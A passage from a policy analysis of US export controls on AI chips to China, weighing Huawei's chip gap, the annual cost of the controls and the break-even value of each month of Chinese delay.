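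The reply is that Huawei is losing ground anyway. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* uses the companies' own plans to calculate that the best American chips will go from about five times as powerful as Huawei's at the time of the report to 17 times as powerful by 2027. Somala and Bye expect a steadier gap, and Huawei has since moved some of its new chips to earlier dates, but neither forecast has Huawei catching up this decade. A larger market share also doesn't necessarily mean higher output, since 90% of a market of 2 million chips is 1.8 million, while 40% of a market of 5 million is 2 million.

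The disagreement is about whether Huawei lacks customers or chipmaking machines. In September 2026 Huawei could not meet demand at home and was limiting deliveries abroad, according to a Reuters report carried by the Ukrainian magazine Компьютерное Обозрение (*Huawei заявила про дефіцит AI-чипів та прискорення випуску нових поколінь*, 2026). If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, banning Nvidia's chips does not raise its output now. The ban does let Huawei charge more and invest more, which will matter if Chinese toolmakers learn to build advanced lithography machines. Somala and Bye think that is unlikely before 2030.

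The controls probably slow China in the next few years and may help it later. Suppose they put China three months further behind than it would otherwise have been in each year to 2030, then two months closer in each year to 2035. People who accept that forecast should favor the controls if they expect the decisive advances in AI before 2030, but worry about them if they expect those advances in the 2030s.

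### What a month of delay has to be worth

Dividing the controls' annual cost by the delay they cause gives a break-even value:

break-even value of a month = annual cost ÷ months of delay caused by the controls

The delay is how much further behind China is in a given year because of the controls. Controls that cost $12 billion a year and cause a four-month delay are worthwhile if each month of delay is worth at least $3 billion a year.

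The costs in earlier sections give a wide range:

- The low case is $1.4 billion a year. Chips are scarce, so Nvidia sells to other customers everything it can't sell to China, and only equipment makers lose sales. Counting their lost sales in full overstates their lost profit but leaves some room for compliance costs.
- The middle case is $10.4 billion, the annual profit equivalent to the fall in suppliers' share prices that the New York Fed study found. That study mainly concerns listed buyers, so the figure only stands in for a moderate cost.
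- The high case is about $63 billion. Nvidia loses $18 billion of sales every quarter and replaces none of them, which at a 75% gross margin costs it $54 billion a year. Equipment makers lose $5.2 billion of sales, and a Chinese ban on gallium and germanium costs another $3.4 billion.

ITIF's $77 billion does not belong in this range, because it is revenue from chips of every kind.

The delay caused by the controls is just as uncertain. By most estimates, the best Chinese models are about four to eight months behind the best American ones. Limited capital and an American head start explain some of that gap, so the table uses delays of one, three and six months.

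| Annual cost | 1 month of delay | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.2 billion |
| $10.4 billion | $10.4 billion | $3.5 billion | $1.7 billion |
| $63 billion | $63 billion | $21 billion | $10.5 billion |

The observed lag already reflects the effect of evasion. Kimi K3 was several months behind even though, if Kratsios is right, Moonshot had export-restricted chips and copied American models. Halving a delay estimated from Kimi K3 to account for smuggling would therefore count the smuggling twice.

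The low case is closest to conditions in 2026. During a shortage, the controls cost Nvidia little because it can sell the chips elsewhere, and they remain as effective because China still does not get those chips. The high case would become more realistic if chip supply caught up with demand outside China. These figures leave out losses to allied firms, such as ASML and the owners of data centers in Malaysia, so they understate the cost to the alliance.

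### Why a month has no agreed price

In the middle case, the controls delay China by three months, and each month costs $3.5 billion. American steel buyers paid about that much each year under the 2018 tariff, or roughly $550,000 for each job that steel mills added. Economists can fairly easily judge the tariff a bad bargain because they know what a steelworker earns and can estimate what the worker would have earned elsewhere. A month of Chinese delay has no market price, so it is harder to judge whether the controls are worth their cost.

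The biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing in 2026, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, or $56 billion a month. The $3.5 billion for a month's lead is far less, but the comparison is loose. Those companies expect to earn their money back from customers, while a delay in China earns the United States nothing directly. A month of American progress also differs from a month of Chinese delay, even if both widen the gap by the same amount.

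Another approach is to ask what disaster the delay might prevent:

value of a month = reduction in the chance of disaster × damage

If a war or a catastrophic failure of AI would do $10 trillion of damage, a month is worth $3.5 billion only if it reduces the probability of that damage by 0.035 percentage points, or about 1 in 2,900. Supporters may find that easy to believe. Critics may think that controls make conflict with China more likely, in which case the month has a negative value. Neither experiments nor the historical record can settle the question, because the probabilities are so small.

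How much a month of lag matters also changes over time. Mowshowitz observes that China's lag has shrunk in months but that "the months are denser now," because AI improves faster. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British finding that the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best one 18 months earlier. At that rate, three months of lag in 2026 could mean a bigger difference in hacking ability than six months did a few years ago.
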